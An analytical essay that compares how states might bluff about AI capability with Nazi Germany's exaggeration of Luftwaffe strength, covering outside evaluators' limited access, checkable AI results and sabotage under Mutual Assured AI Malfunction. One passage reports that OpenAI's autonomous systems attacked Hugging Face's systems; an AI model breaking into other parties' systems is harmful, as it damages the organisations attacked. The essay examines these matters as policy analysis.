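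Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit with access to a handful of models, including at least one internal model. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, the models a rival would most want to know about. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Critics think this is too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

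Evaluators such as METR are there to judge safety, and nobody has asked them to certify a country's strength to its rivals. Their presence still makes some exaggeration riskier, because they might publicly contradict a company that boasted about a model they had examined. The British government had no such check on Göring's claims about the Luftwaffe. But evaluators can provide this check only where a company admits them, and a secret government project could keep them out.

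More openness would carry a risk, because evidence detailed enough to convince a rival might also help it catch up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a tension between the transparency that signalling requires and concerns about privacy and security. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

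Secrecy can also make outsiders underestimate an AI programme. Germany similarly hid its air strength before March 1935. METR, an outside inspector, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it more plausible than Anthropic did that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

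### Results that anyone can check

Some AI results can convince people who have no access to the model that produced them. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) concerns a set of elliptic curves, which are used to secure digital communications. The US National Security Agency had supplied the "seed" numbers for these curves, without explanation, for a standard adopted in 2000. The best available story was that an agency employee had produced the seeds from a joking sentence and later forgotten it. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem of the seeds' origin to an internal version of Claude without mentioning that story, and the model solved it in under half an hour.

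The seeds turned out to come from an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on a computer's clock in 1997–98. Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years before it was found. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) explains that he checked the claim by writing his own program. It starts the generator with a given time, takes twenty bytes as a possible seed, and rejects the seed if it does not produce a valid curve. This procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the agency's published set contains, and nobody has found a good explanation.

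Valsorda did not have to trust Anthropic because a wrong answer would have failed his test, which makes the result much harder to fake than a flypast. The result is weaker evidence of the model's ability. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and a computer can try that many starting times fairly quickly, so the hard part was thinking of the right generator, which a person could have done. The public can confirm the answer but has only Anthropic's account of how little help Claude received.

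A company can also choose which results to publicise. If a model solves only one in a hundred of the hard problems it attempts, it still has about an 87 per cent chance of solving at least one in 200 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), and outsiders may never hear about the failures. Germany did something similar when it showed a specially built Do 17 at Zurich. Selective publicity explains a long run of successes less easily. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to generate solutions to hundreds of mathematical proofs, which would have been very hard for a weak programme to match.

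Even a long run of solved problems may not show how much the computing cost, how often the model fails at ordinary work, or how many copies its owner can run at once. These are the closest equivalents to the share of Luftwaffe aircraft fit to fly and the supply of trained crews. A state could truthfully say that its model produced a brilliant proof, yet lack the hardware to run that model across its armed forces.

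### From a score to expected damage

British planners in the 1930s had a formula for estimating casualties from bombs, though its main number was badly wrong. There is no agreed formula for estimating military damage from AI capability scores, which usually come from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities as a research aim. Even with that understanding, a military forecast would need to estimate how widely a state could use the model, how well its rival's defences would work, and what the state intended to do.

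Errors in such a chain multiply, so a forecast based on four factors that are each three times too high will be 81 times too high. British planners' worst case in 1938 was about ten times too high.

Experts can offer judgement where measurement is lacking. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders to examine AI's effects on deterrence, national resources and governments' ability to understand events. Such interviews are good evidence of what officials expect. But British officials in the 1930s sincerely expected a knock-out blow, and their agreement did not make the forecast more accurate.

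Real incidents also provide some evidence. NPR reports that in 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack showed that AI can break into a working company's systems. But it is a poor basis for predicting what AI could do to a military network whose defenders expect an attack, just as the raids on Guernica and Barcelona were a poor basis for predicting what bombing would do to London.

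When evidence is this thin, the feared outcome can dominate the estimate. In the threshold model, raising the loss from resisting a strong opponent from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold for conceding from 8 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Anyone who believed that a rival's AI might end their country's independence would therefore need little further persuasion to concede.

### Who gains from a high estimate

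As in the 1930s, some of the people best placed to judge AI capability have a stake in how it is judged. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios observed that they had to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast and assure governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Investors reward claims of great ability, but regulators may respond to them with restrictions. OpenAI's statement about Astra's cyber abilities may have been both an honest warning and good advertising.

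The employees' warnings are harder to dismiss as advertising, because some of those who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit before safety, and some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

A government might repeat its companies' claims without knowing how far to trust them, much as Hitler relied on Göring's totals. Foreign governments could mistake a company's product launch for a deliberate message from the state, whereas in 1938 foreigners knew that Göring spoke for the government. CSET points out that some signals are unintentional and that private firms' interests may conflict with those of their home countries.

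The final condition is that giving in to the demand looks less harmful than resisting it. Hitler demanded a specific territory by a specific date. A state with an apparent lead in AI might ask a rival to lift trade restrictions or stay out of a regional dispute, and some of those concessions could seem minor compared with the danger. But the state would have to explain what would happen if the rival refused, and the threat of having better AI is much vaguer than the threat of an air raid.

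### Sabotage instead of concession

Exaggerating AI capability could provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They might start with covert cyberattacks on the systems that train the AI and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter each state from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

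A false claim to be close to superintelligence could provoke the same attack as a true one, because a saboteur acts on what it believes. When Hitler began to exaggerate, he had less reason to fear a preventive war than in 1933.

The two cases also differ in what a concession would achieve. In September 1938 Hitler threatened war unless he got the Sudetenland, so giving it to him removed the immediate danger. If the danger is a rival's AI project, lifting a trade restriction leaves the project running. The table shows the difference with illustrative numbers. The defender thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is strong. The other costs come from the threshold model (10 for conceding, 2 for resisting a weak rival, 100 for facing a strong one). Sabotage works four times out of five, and if it fails, the defender faces the expected cost of resisting.

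| Defender's response | Expected cost if conceding ends the danger | Expected cost if the project continues |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | 10 | 30 |
| Resist | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Sabotage at a cost of 8 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Sabotage at a cost of 40, because it risks nuclear war | 44.3 | 44.3 |

Conceding gives the defender the smallest expected loss in the first column. In the second column the expected loss from conceding is 30, because the defender gives up 10 and still faces a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. The best response in that column is a cheap and reliable cyberattack. If the only effective sabotage risks nuclear war, the defender does better to resist, which in practice would probably mean speeding up its own AI programme.

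The bluffing state could try to make concession attractive again by promising to halt its project or share the results, but this would work only if its rival believed the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines this problem by reversing Fearon's signalling games, so that a state tries to prove its restraint instead of its resolve. Besides tying its hands or sinking costs, the state can accept costs that continue over time or that it can later reduce. Using an AI lead to extract concessions would make any of these signals less convincing.

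Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. If he is right, states could miss a real project or attack one that was much less advanced than they feared, a serious weakness in MAIM as a way of keeping the peace. Bluffing would still be risky, because a government that cannot observe its rival's progress has to give more weight to what the rival claims.

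*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that states would attack a rival's AI programme. Cyberattacks might not stop it, and since both leading countries have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But the paper allows that a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage. That would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly in an "intelligence explosion", rapidly improving itself.

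On that reasoning, a moderate exaggeration would probably not provoke an attack, but it might not win much either. A claim alarming enough to win a large concession would also be the most likely to provoke sabotage.

Rearmament seems a more likely response than either. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the argument for racing to build superintelligence assumes that states know it could bring a decisive military advantage. A government unaware of this would not have that motive to race. A rival's boasts could supply it, just as Hitler's claim of air parity alarmed the British Cabinet into speeding up its air programme.

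### Where 1938 is a poor guide

Most writers on superintelligence compare it with nuclear weapons, though Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions how appropriate even that analogy is. A 1930s air force is a more distant comparison, and it fails in several ways.

AI capability can change much faster than the Luftwaffe's strength did. The Luftwaffe's first-line strength, excluding transports, grew by about 20 per cent in the eleven months after Munich. The rate of improvement of the AI systems METR was assessing had roughly doubled. A state that falsely claimed an ability might have it within months, before foreign intelligence could expose the lie. Estimates of a rival's AI also go out of date sooner, so a government that waited for certainty could end up confirming only the rival's earlier capabilities.

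AI also has no good equivalent of first-line strength. An analyst can count data centres and estimate how many chips they hold, but a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same chips. Once a company has trained a model, it can copy it at little cost, whereas each additional bomber had to be built and crewed. Copies still need chips to run on, so counting chips remains useful, mainly for estimating how widely a state could use a model it already has.

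Nuclear weapons are probably the largest difference from 1938. Britain then believed that Germany could destroy London, and it had no comparable means of retaliation. The United States and China can each threaten to destroy the other, whatever their AI can do. To force a large concession from either, a bluffer might have to claim that its AI could disable the other side's nuclear forces. It could hardly prove this without attacking them, and the claim would give the rival an urgent reason to act first.
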